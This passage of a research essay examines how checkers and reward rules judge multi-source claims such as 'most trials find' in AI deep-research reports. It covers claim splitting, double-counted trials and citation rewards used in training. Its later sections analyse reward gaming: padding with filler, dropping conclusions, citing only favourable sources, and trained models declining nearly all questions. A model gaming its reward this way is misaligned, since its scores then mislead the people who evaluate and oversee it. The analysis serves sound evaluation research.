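The fourth step is especially useful for research prose. Suppose a review of the tutoring trials concluded, "A may improve reading scores slightly compared with B, but the evidence on maths is very uncertain." A splitter could return "The evidence on maths is very uncertain", which is faithful to the sentence but omits the treatment and the comparison. The fourth step would change this to "The evidence on whether A improves maths scores compared with B is very uncertain."

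Two doctors assessed 469 facts split from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4 per cent of the facts faithful to the sentence and 96.0 per cent complete. The facts covered everything in 98.0 per cent of the sentences, and there was no redundancy for 90.5 per cent. These very good results suggest that research prose can be split without ruining it.

But the averages don't distinguish between kinds of claim. A failure rate of 2 per cent means four sentences out of 200. If ten of the 200 contained a claim about "most" studies, all four failures could have been among those ten. Jung and colleagues also didn't report the same ratings for a splitter built for biographies, so the figures don't show whether the extra steps were necessary.

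A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, labels each of the agent's facts as supported, contradicted or not supported by the Cochrane review. The precision score penalizes contradictions twice:

$$\text{precision} = (\text{share supported}) \times (1 - \text{share contradicted})$$

If the review supports six of ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the facts in Cochrane's conclusion that the agent's answer supports. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

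Judging the facts was much harder than splitting them. Two doctors agreed on only 69.1 per cent of the labels for precision and 83.2 per cent for recall, and needed about six minutes per fact. The judge model agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. Annotators agreed far more often on the biographies that Min and colleagues studied. The two studies used somewhat different labels, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty of checking facts remains even after a good split.

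For the main test, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. They blocked pages that mentioned Cochrane, along with search results published after the review, so that agents couldn't copy the answer. The best of the eight systems in the original comparison, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 with these blocks and 0.508 when it was free to find the review. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the blocks.

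Much of the shortfall in scores probably comes from the agents rather than from bad splitting. When Jung and colleagues submitted each review's own conclusion as if an agent had written it, those conclusions scored 0.95, so the splitter and judge lose little when a correct answer uses the review's wording. They might lose more when an agent words a correct conclusion differently. But in 18 of the 20 research logs that the team read, the agent made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating very uncertain findings.

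The study still leaves out the hardest part of checking a research report. The judge compares each of the agent's facts with one Cochrane review, for which reviewers have already found and combined the trials, so it never has to count them. The study shows that splitting can work on research conclusions when there is a trusted synthesis to check them against, but people often commission a deep research report because they don't have such a synthesis.

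### An experiment that would settle it

The *DeepFact* comparison is strong evidence that complete checkers built for simpler texts do badly on research reports. The evidence against their splitters is weaker, and consists mostly of worked examples and arguments about the logic of words like "most". The only direct measurement on research prose found little loss, but it used a splitter designed for the purpose.

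To find out how much the splitter matters, researchers would have to change only the splitter. They could collect 200 sentences of each of the five multi-source kinds from research reports, plus 200 single-source sentences for comparison. Each sentence would come with a fixed set of sources small enough for experts to read in full and agree on a verdict. Half the sentences of each kind should be true, and some of those true sentences should be broad, because the known-true claims in *DeepFact* were all narrow.

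Each sentence would then go through several conditions:

- no splitting
- FACTSCORE's splitter
- the same splitter with an instruction to leave counts and comparisons whole
- the pipeline that Jung and colleagues built for Cochrane conclusions

The same verifier would receive all the sources every time, and the same rule would combine its verdicts on each sentence's claims. Before the verifier ran, people who hadn't seen the sources would check whether each sentence entails all of its claims, and whether the claims together entail the sentence. They could use the second check to find sentences that lost the word "most" when they were split.

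If verdicts got worse only where the claims had lost part of the meaning, the problem would be in the splitter. If they got worse even where the meaning was intact, the problem would be in the verifier or the rule for combining its verdicts. A second run could use each splitter's claims to guide the search, because that may have produced the gains in *QUANTEMP*.

The results would have to be reported separately for each kind of claim, since good results on ordinary sentences could hide a failure on the rarer kinds. The numbers of claims proposed here should be large enough to tell two splitters apart. Suppose two splitters led to different verdicts on 40 of the 200 claims about majorities, and one splitter was right on 30 of those 40. If the splitters were equally good, a result at least that uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 experiments. With only 20 such claims, the same proportions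 would mean 4 different verdicts, with one splitter right on 3 of them, which could easily happen by chance.

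## Which studies does "most" cover, and which count as separate?

An experimenter can give every checker the same fixed set of sources, but a research report rarely specifies which set its claims cover. "Most trials find that A outperforms B" could refer to the trials the agent cites, the ones it opened, or every trial ever run, and the checker has to choose one of these sets before it can count.

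### One sentence, several source sets

Suppose the agent opened all seven tutoring reports but cited only the four that favour A. Suppose also that two further trials, both with B ahead, never reached publication. If each report counts as one trial for now, the sentence fares as follows:

| Source set | A is ahead in | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|
| The four cited reports | 4 of 4 | yes |
| The first five search results, R1 to R5 | 2 of 5 | no |
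| The reports from 2020 onwards | 3 of 4 | yes |
| All seven opened reports | 4 of 7 | yes |
| The seven reports and the two unpublished trials | 4 of 9 | no |

All five counts are correct, so two checkers can disagree about the sentence without either making a mistake. The methods behind the five positions do look in different places:

| Position | Where its methods look for evidence |
|---|---|
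| Split into single facts | Wikipedia (FACTSCORE) or web search results (VERISCORE) |
| Keep the sentence whole | The cited passages (ALCE), or those plus a separate verdict on everything found (*CompareDR*) |
| Separate findings from inference | Documents cited in the same paragraph (*Thomson*), or the agent's notes and their sources (VeriTrail) |
| Translate into a count or calculation | Every row of a fixed table (Evergreen) or a company's filing (VeriFin) |
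| Grade the wording | The cited documents (SmoothScore) or all the studies a review has found (GRADE) |

Readers can check a claim about "most trials" against the cited documents, but the writer chose those documents and can make the claim easier to pass by leaving out contrary trials. The documents that the agent opened are a better set to check against, because a program can take the list from the agent's log. But the agent may have searched badly, and most readers will take "most trials" to mean most of all the trials that exist.

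Nobody can collect every study, and the missing ones are not a random sample. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how this affects AI systems that propose new research. Its example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The theory failed to replicate in a large study across many laboratories, but an AI system could still propose an intervention based on it, and an automated evaluator could reward the proposal for its many supporting citations.

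### Whose views a search counts

When a search engine picks the sources, the writer no longer chooses them, but the search still favors some sources over others. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, which answers questions by summarizing Reddit discussions. They sent it 10,000 questions based on real posts, three times each, and collected 14.68 million comments from the discussions it used.

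The sources often changed between runs a few hours apart. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8 per cent of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6 per cent of the time for those from small ones. When the posts were the same, the answers usually were too. A phrase like "most users recommend" may therefore refer to different users from one run to the next.

The system also tended to select comments that were already popular. The typical comment it selected scored higher than 91 per cent of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45 per cent for the typical comment it did not select. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1 per cent of all comments but 0.53 per cent of those selected.

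A comment's score depends on when it was posted as well as on how many readers agree with it. The selected comments had typically appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Favoring popular comments could still be defended, because each may reflect the views of hundreds of readers who only voted. Popular comments may also be better answers, which an observational study can't fully rule out. Leaving out unpopular comments will seldom reverse a large majority, but it can hide the minority, so that "most people" becomes "everyone".

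The answers also don't show how many people a statement comes from. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the quoted comments and 0.06 per cent of the answers written from them. One person's experience can then read like general advice, and a checker with only the answer cannot tell how many people reported it.

### Deciding which studies belong

Even with a fixed list of documents, somebody has to decide which ones are about the question. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, tested how much this decision changes when people read whole papers. Based on titles, abstracts and similar information, they classed 74 of 86 papers on teams of people and AI systems as core evidence and the other 12 as borderline.

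After reading the full texts, they moved 36 of the 74 papers out of the core and four of the 12 into it. That left 42 core papers, so a majority is now 22 papers instead of 38. The word "team" had misled them because it covered very different arrangements. One paper studied a doctor reviewing videos with AI advice, and another studied a simulated intensive-care team coordinating with an AI agent. Only the second is direct evidence on how several people work together.

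Shi and colleagues chose papers from areas where such mistakes seemed likely to matter, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. Even among the 53 papers on which four runs of language models agreed, 32 per cent of the classifications differed from the full-text labels. An agent that decides from abstracts which trials to count could make the same mistake.

### Two reports of one trial

After identifying which documents belong, the checker must work out how many studies they describe. Under the Cochrane handbook's rule, which Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) set out in *Collecting data*, reviewers must link all the reports of one study and count them as a single study. They should still keep the secondary reports, which may contain useful details about the study's design or results.

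Reports of the same trial can be hard to link because they may share no authors, not mention each other, and even give different results. Li and colleagues recommend comparing registration numbers, authors, sponsors, locations, dates, numbers of participants and details of the treatment. If doubts remain, reviewers may have to ask the researchers.

Language models can recognise the link and still ignore it when they weigh the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, posted in October 2026, tested five models on 14 groups of medical evidence, each built around one claim. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, the researchers first give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

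Each model did two tasks in separate calls. In the recognition task, it received both possible additions and had to identify which one provided independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it received only one of them, judged the combined evidence, and flagged whether the addition was independent corroboration.

Three of the original groups tested this directly. In each group, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten recognition calls, but in all five aggregation calls it labeled the second report of the same trial as independent corroboration. It treated exact copies as duplicates or as no change in all 45 control calls. The smaller models Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B showed the same contrast in some groups, although the researchers rejected many of these models' answers for breaking the required format.

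These results don't show that a repeated report raised the verdict. The researchers chose to measure the flag rather than the support score because a second report can add useful detail, and because a claim can remain supported even when the model miscounts the studies behind it. But the number of studies is part of a "most trials find" claim, so a model that miscounts them could easily get the verdict wrong.

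In two later groups, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers told the models to group the evidence by trial before judging it. The table shows how often each model wrongly flagged the same-trial report, before and after:

| Model | HIV treatment | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4/5 → 0/5 | 4/5 → 0/5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5/5 → 5/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5/5 → 5/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0/5 → 0/5 | 5/5 → no valid answers |
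| Ministral-3-8B | no valid answers | 5/5 → 0/5 |

The models credited the trial that really was independent in every valid answer, before and after the instruction was added, so the instruction didn't make them refuse credit to everything.

The gap between recognition and aggregation may partly come from the prompts. The recognition prompt explained that a later report of the same study is not independent, but the ordinary aggregation prompt did not. That would fit GPT-5.5's improvement once the instructions included the rule, but it doesn't explain why Qwen and Gemma failed to improve. It is safer to group the reports by trial first and give the verifier one entry per trial.

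In the tutoring example, A is ahead in three of the six trials after grouping, so "most trials" is false. Grouping also reduces A's average lead from 2 points to 1.

Sources can still depend on each other after reports of the same trial are merged. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that ten papers analysing one dataset are not ten independent confirmations. *Dead Science Walking* describes a newer problem, in which one AI system cites another's output as if it were separate evidence. If an eighth document on the tutoring programmes were an AI-written summary of R6, it would look like further support for A without adding a trial.

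### What counting studies can show

The checker also needs a criterion for "finds". The Cochrane handbook says to count the direction of each result and ignore whether it is statistically significant. In McKenzie and Brennan's invented review of midwife care, ten of the 12 studies favour midwife-led care, but only four have a statistically significant result. "Most studies find a benefit" is therefore true if the checker goes by direction, but false if it counts only significant results.

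Counting significant results can become less reliable as studies are added. McKenzie and Brennan cite a finding by Hedges and Vevea that the method's chance of detecting a real effect falls towards zero as the number of studies grows, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

Suppose A really is better, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30 per cent chance of a significant result. The chance that more than half the trials are significant is about 5 per cent with ten trials and below one in 10,000 with 100, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 30 per cent as trials are added. Yet each trial has about a 92 per cent chance of putting A ahead, so counting the trials that favour A, regardless of significance, would almost certainly give A a majority.

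A count of directions can therefore help show whether there is an effect, but neither kind of count shows how large it is. In the midwife example, the median odds ratio is 1.32, so the odds of a woman being satisfied were about a third higher with midwife-led care. Ten of 12 studies could also favour midwife-led care if the odds were 2 per cent higher, or five times as high.

Counts also don't reflect the size or quality of the studies. *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024) gives an example in which a count favors four negative results over three positive ones, even though the positive ones may come from much larger and more rigorous studies. The six tutoring trials split three to three, but if the trial in R6 and R7 had ten times as many pupils as each of the others, an average weighted by the number of pupils would put A ahead by 5.2 points.

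### Ahead on average, but not on most

Counts and averages can also disagree about rankings. Papers on AI models often call a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score over a set of test datasets. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined what such an average leaves open, using ten public leaderboards and up to 20 top models from each. For each of the 1,702 pairs of models, Oh took the one with the better average and applied three tests:

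- Effect size divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the leads on individual datasets. The result should be above 0.2.
- Win rate is the share of datasets on which the model is ahead. It should be above 60 per cent.
- Breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would wipe out or reverse the lead. It should be above 20 per cent.

The model with the better average failed at least one test in about 52 per cent of all pairs. The rate ranged from 39 to 75 per cent across the ten leaderboards and was below half on four of them. These figures depend on where Oh set the thresholds. A simpler result, closer to the meaning of "most", is that the model with the better average won on half or fewer of the datasets in about a quarter of all pairs, ranging from 12 to 45 per cent by leaderboard.

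The choice of measure can make a large difference. Two of the leaderboards cover the same forecasting models and data, but one averages the errors and the other averages their squares, which gives large errors much more weight. The higher-ranked model won on half or fewer of the datasets in 18 per cent of pairs with plain errors and in 45 per cent with squared errors.

Adding datasets may not help either. On MMLU, an exam for language models, 30 per cent of pairs failed at least one test when Oh used seven subjects, and 39 per cent failed at least one when Oh used all 57. Oh argues that datasets in one benchmark often share sources and design choices, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent datasets would.

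"A ranks above B on average" and "A beats B on most datasets" are separate claims, and a checker shouldn't accept evidence for one as proof of the other. None of this makes the averages wrong. Oh accepts that they help people choose good models, and a win rate has the same weaknesses as any vote count.

The same tests work on the tutoring results, with trials in place of datasets:

| Test | Seven reports | Six trials | Oh's threshold |
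|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.43 | 0.24 | above 0.2 |
| Win rate | 57% | 50% | above 60% |
| Breakdown point | 29% | 17% | above 20% |

Double counting changes the last result from a fail to a pass, because reversing A's lead requires removing two reports if all seven are counted separately, but only one trial if the six trials are counted instead.

### What the splitter should write out

Before anyone can check "most trials find that A outperforms B", the splitter has to fill in four things the agent left unsaid:

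| Part | A reasonable choice | What another choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Set | The trials described in R1 to R7 | With only the reports from 2020 onwards, A is ahead in 2 of 3 trials. |
| Unit counted | One trial, however many reports it has | With reports as the unit, A is ahead in 4 of 7. |
| Criterion for "finds" | A's pupils had the higher average score | With statistical significance, the table doesn't contain the answer. |
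| Threshold | More than half | With "at least half", 3 of 6 would pass. |

The rewritten claim is "In more than half of the trials described in R1 to R7, A's pupils had a higher average score than B's." A program can check this, and it is false.

The sentence itself often doesn't specify these choices. Claimify discards sentences that stay ambiguous in context, which could leave the report's main conclusion unchecked. It would be better to look for the choices in the rest of the report, use stated defaults where the report gives none, and tell the reader when another reasonable choice would change the verdict.

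The rewritten claim is also narrower than the agent's wording because it covers only the trials in R1 to R7. The agent could avoid the problem by writing "We found six trials of A against B, and each programme was ahead in three."

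## What each rule teaches a model that is trained on it

Whether an agent learns to write such a careful sentence depends on how the reward scores that sentence. A checker's mistake can do much more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose a checker rejects every "most" claim, true or false. In a benchmark, all the agents lose marks, but their ranking hardly changes if they write about the same number of such claims. In training, the model learns to write like its higher-scoring reports, which will tend to be the ones without "most".

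Even a small penalty can affect training, because the usual methods compare each report's score with the average for a group of reports on the same question, then divide by the group's spread. If eight reports differ only in whether they contain one rejected claim, the training signal is the same whether that claim lowers the score by 0.09 or 0.009. But real reports differ in many other ways, and the Thomson developers note that a judge model may score the same answer differently on repeated calls, so noise can outweigh a penalty as small as 0.009.

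### Three rules for one sentence

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a research agent with a citation reward adapted from *DR Tulu* (2025). If a claim has citations, a judge reads all the cited snippets together and rates their support as 1, 0.5 or 0 and their relevance as 1 or 0. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two. A sentence without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. Numbers, comparisons and empirical results need citations, while transitions and a "summary following already cited claims" don't.

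After seven cited results, "Most trials find that A outperforms B" is both a comparison and a summary, so the judge could either require a citation or exempt the sentence. Adding "by 2 points on average" makes the exemption less likely. But the judge never checks the count when making this decision, so a false summary can earn full marks as easily as a true one. The rule works better when the agent cites its sources. Because the judge rates the snippets together, the agent loses nothing by including the three contrary reports, and a small bonus for citing up to six different sources encourages it to include them.

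The verifier in *Dr.Credit* is stricter. It lets several sources support a claim together, but they must support it directly, and "a plausible inference" is not enough. In the prompt's example, the claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million passes because one source reports the launch and another the funding. The prompt has no example of a count, and a strict judge might treat "most trials" as an inference and score it 0.

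The sentence may score poorly even with a lenient judge, because the claim's score is the harmonic mean of the joint verdict and the share of cited sources that individually support the claim. If no single report supports "most", the share and the score are both 0, even when the joint verdict is perfect. If the judge counts each favourable report as support, the share is 4/7, and a perfect joint verdict gives a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The agent can then raise the score to 1 by citing only the four favourable reports.

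*Thomson* raises an uncited claim to full marks if it follows from claims that have already passed. It is the only one of the three that checks the reasoning behind an uncited summary.

| How the agent writes "Most trials find that A outperforms B" | Zhu and colleagues | *Dr.Credit* | *Thomson* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation, after the seven cited results | 1 or 0 | probably not scored | 1 if promoted, otherwise 0.1 |
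| Citing all seven reports | probably 1 | 0 or 0.73 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Citing only the four favourable reports | probably 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 or 1 |

None of the three rules requires the judge to group reports by trial, so a judge following any of them could give the sentence full marks even though A is ahead in only three of the six trials.

### What the training runs found

All three models improved during reinforcement learning:

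| Work | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Citation precision on scientific questions | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Citation recall on the same questions | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| *Dr.Credit* | Average score on four benchmarks | 52.4 | 61.7 |
| *Dr.Credit* | Score on criteria that ask for reasoning | 75.3 | 90.0 |
| *Thomson*, small model | Claims entailed by their citations | 47% | 65% |
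| *Thomson*, small model | Uncited claims | 13% | about 1% |

None of these runs tests the citation rule. Zhu and colleagues varied how they built their rubrics, the lists of criteria for each report, and kept the rest of the reward the same. The comparison run in *Dr.Credit* averaged 58.2 with the same citation rule, so the remaining 3.5 points came from rewarding individual searches and page visits for the new evidence they find, which is the paper's main idea.

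The *Thomson* figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of all claims. The share of entailed claims rises if the model cites better sources, but also if it drops claims it can't support or adds easy ones. The developers think the model eliminated most uncited claims by adding citations to paragraphs that had none. Citing one favourable report for a "most" claim could raise its score from 0.1 to 0.5 without making the claim any better supported.

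On legal questions, the small model's factuality score rose from 0.79 to 0.87 over all of its later training while its relevance score fell from 0.98 to 0.86, which is one possible sign of padding. The evidence is weak because relevance rose slightly on tax and journalism questions, and the training included many other rewards.

Citation rules also make up only part of each reward. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric half the total weight and use seven criteria per question on average, so a typical one counts for 0.5/7, or about 0.07. In a report of 50 claims, an uncited sentence that needs a citation lowers the reward by 0.2 × 0.6/50, or 0.0024. If one criterion is to say which programme most trials favour, the agent gains about 30 times as much by saying so as it loses by leaving out the citation.

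That should keep conclusions in the reports, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. About 42 per cent of the criteria cover reasoning, and the judge gets no source documents for these, so it may reward a confident but false claim about a majority as much as a true one. *Dr.Credit*, which uses the same kind of rubric, reports a large gain on reasoning criteria. This suggests that a strict citation rule doesn't stop a model from drawing conclusions when another part of the reward depends on them, but it doesn't show whether those conclusions were right.

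### What an average favours

The next scores are arithmetic based on the weights in *Thomson*, not observed behaviour. They show what the factuality reward would favour by itself if the second judge did not promote the "most" claim:

| Claims in the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Nine supported facts and one uncited "most" claim | 9.1/10 = 0.91 |
| The nine supported facts alone | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| All ten claims and nine more easy facts | 18.1/19 = 0.95 |
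| The "most" claim alone | 0.10 |
| The "most" claim and four supported results | 4.1/5 = 0.82 |

The model can therefore gain 0.09 by dropping the report's main conclusion, or 0.04 by keeping it and adding nine unrequested facts. In the last two rows, a sentence that names four trials scores 0.10 whole and 0.82 if the extractor splits it and also lists the trials as supported claims. None of these scores depends on whether "most" is true.

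More generally, adding a claim raises an average only if the claim scores higher than the current average. If the other claims average 0.7, adding an uncited "most" claim raises the expected average when its chance of promotion is above two thirds, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, and if they average 0.91, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. As the rest of the report improves, the model has to be surer of a conclusion before including it would be expected to raise the average.

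### Filler and refusals

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds terms for detail and relevance to the usual precision. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

Here $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the extra terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. With nine supported claims and one unsupported, the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. Dropping the unsupported claim raises it to 9/10, or 0.9. Keeping that claim and adding nine easy facts also gives 0.9 (18/20).

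*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproducibility study from October 2026, trained a model on this reward and examined the biographies it wrote. About 36 per cent of them contained filler, claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. The average reward rose with the number of filler claims. The relevance term contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

In the study, answers with more filler received higher rewards, but the results don't show that training taught the model to write filler. The average number of filler claims per biography fell from 1.4 before training to 1.1 after it, and on general factual questions the average rose only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The run used only about a tenth of the original number of training steps, so a longer run might have produced more filler. The study also counted filler in existing answers instead of inserting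 it, so part of the higher reward may have come from those answers being longer and containing more supported claims of every kind.

There is more direct evidence that models learn to leave things out. Another method in the study, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, attempting an answer earns $3p - 1$ on average, so declining is better whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In four of the study's training runs, the model ended up declining 97 to 100 per cent of the questions. With the original recipe, which has an extra stage of supervised training and a lower learning rate, it declined only about 0.2 per cent, so this incentive doesn't always make a model decline too often.

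The KnowRL team's released model shows how misleading the resulting score can be. It declined to answer 93 per cent of 500 factual questions, while the model it started from declined 10 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A research agent could raise its factuality score in the same way by writing fewer conclusions, although other parts of a report also earn marks and there is no explicit reward for declining.

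### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give important claims more weight. In the later stage of its training, *Thomson* has a judge label each sentence as material, supporting or non-essential, depending on whether removing it would change the advice. This discourages filler, but also weighting the factuality score by importance would increase the gain from dropping a low-scoring conclusion. Suppose the "most" claim scores 0.1 and counts five times as much as each of the nine supported facts. The report then scores (9 + 5 × 0.1)/14, or 0.68. Dropping the claim still raises the score to 1, so the gain from dropping it grows from 0.09 to 0.32.

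Importance weights therefore need a fixed list of questions that the report must answer, so that leaving one unanswered scores 0. The completeness reward in *Thomson* uses such lists, which experts wrote along with the training questions. Zhu and colleagues generated their 9,064 sets of criteria with language models for about $180. For multi-source claims, though, the list has to include the right answer, which somebody has to find by reading the trials.

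Another remedy is to score each conclusion by its weakest necessary part. "Most trials find that A outperforms B" needs accurate results from the individual trials, a complete list, one entry per trial and a correct count. If any of these fails, the conclusion fails, however many easy facts are added. A geometric mean, which *Thomson* uses for its reasoning and drafting rubrics, is a compromise between the ordinary mean and the minimum. Four claims at 1.0 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.82, a geometric mean of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.1. Adding easy facts still dilutes the effect of a low score on the geometric mean, but more slowly than on the ordinary mean.

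With the minimum, one checking error is enough to make a sound conclusion fail, a problem the older checkers in *DeepFact* also had. Applying the minimum to a whole report would be worse, because most long reports contain at least one error. All the reports in a group could then get the same low score, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

A coarse reward can work about as well as a finely graded one. *Only Say What You Know* compares training on VERISCORE's graded score with training on a reward that takes only two values. For four models, the average results on five benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points out of 100. The benchmarks test general factuality and don't separately test conclusions drawn from several sources.

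A program could check counts and calculations separately by recomputing them from the sources. This is the only remedy here that tests the inference by calculation rather than by a judge's opinion. It could be expensive at the scale of training. Zhu and colleagues generated 71,680 reports in their main run. Checking one claim in each at 18 cents, the cost of Evergreen's cheapest version, would cost about $12,900, compared with their whole training budget of about $1,700. However, Evergreen's collections each contained more than 1,000 items, so a count over seven trial reports would cost far less.

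A model trained with a counting program could also pad its report with correct but useless counts, such as "all seven reports name both programmes". The program will also be unable to check some claims, like the calculations on which VeriFin abstains. If an abstention scores 0, the model learns to avoid difficult calculations, but if abstentions are left out of the score, it may learn to write calculations that nobody can check. It is probably safest to pass those claims to a judge and score them on its verdict, with a lower maximum score than for a recomputed answer.

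Another option is to grade the wording. SmoothScore could penalise an agent for writing "most trials" when the results are evenly split. But it grades only the conclusions a report contains, so it too needs a penalty for leaving conclusions out.

Rewarding only new evidence would discourage repetition. When *Dr.Credit* scores a page visit, the judge is shown what earlier pages established and gives no credit for repeating it. Without that history, the average score on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points. A reward for claims in the final report could work the same way, so R7 would earn nothing for repeating R6's result. But the agent might then stop searching too soon. During training in *Dr.Credit*, the average number of turns per research run fell from 13.2 to 7.8. Shorter searches didn't hurt the benchmark scores, but an agent checking a claim about most trials needs to find the contrary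 ones, even when they seem to add little.

### Training runs that vary only the rule

A simple test could come before any training. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, such as wrong names and dates, and checked whether the original scored higher on their rubrics. It did 93.9 per cent of the time. The same test with altered majorities, averages and trends would show whether a reward scores true multi-source claims above false ones, which it must do to teach a model to prefer the true ones.

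To find out what a rule does in training, researchers would have to start from the same model, use the same questions and sources, and change only how the reward treats multi-source claims. They could compare four rules:

- Exempt summaries of cited claims from needing a citation.
- Require direct support from the cited sources.
- Promote claims that verified findings imply.
- Recompute counts and calculations with a program.

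The sources should have known answers. Some sets of sources should contain two reports of one trial, and some should have a majority that reverses when the agent reads all the reports instead of the first five. Each rule would need several training runs, because results can vary by chance. The reproducibility study trained each method only once on its common benchmark and lists this as a limitation. At the price Zhu and colleagues estimate for their own training, three runs for each of the four rules would cost about $20,000, plus the cost of preparing the sources and checking the reports.

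The main results would be how many multi-source claims remain in each report and how many of those are true. The share of true claims would not be enough, because it can rise while their number falls. Suppose reports start with five such claims, three of them true, and training leaves one claim, which is true 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, but the average report now contains 0.9 true claims instead of three. The researchers should also count single-source facts, to check whether the agent is padding its reports with them, and record how often it cites contrary reports.

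If the number of multi-source claims fell under the direct-support rule but not under the others, that would confirm the worry about dropped conclusions. If the exemption kept the number from falling but more of the claims were false, the model would have learned to summarise without counting. The fixed list of required answers would need its own test, comparing each rule with and without the list, because the list may affect whether the model writes a conclusion more than any of the citation rules do.
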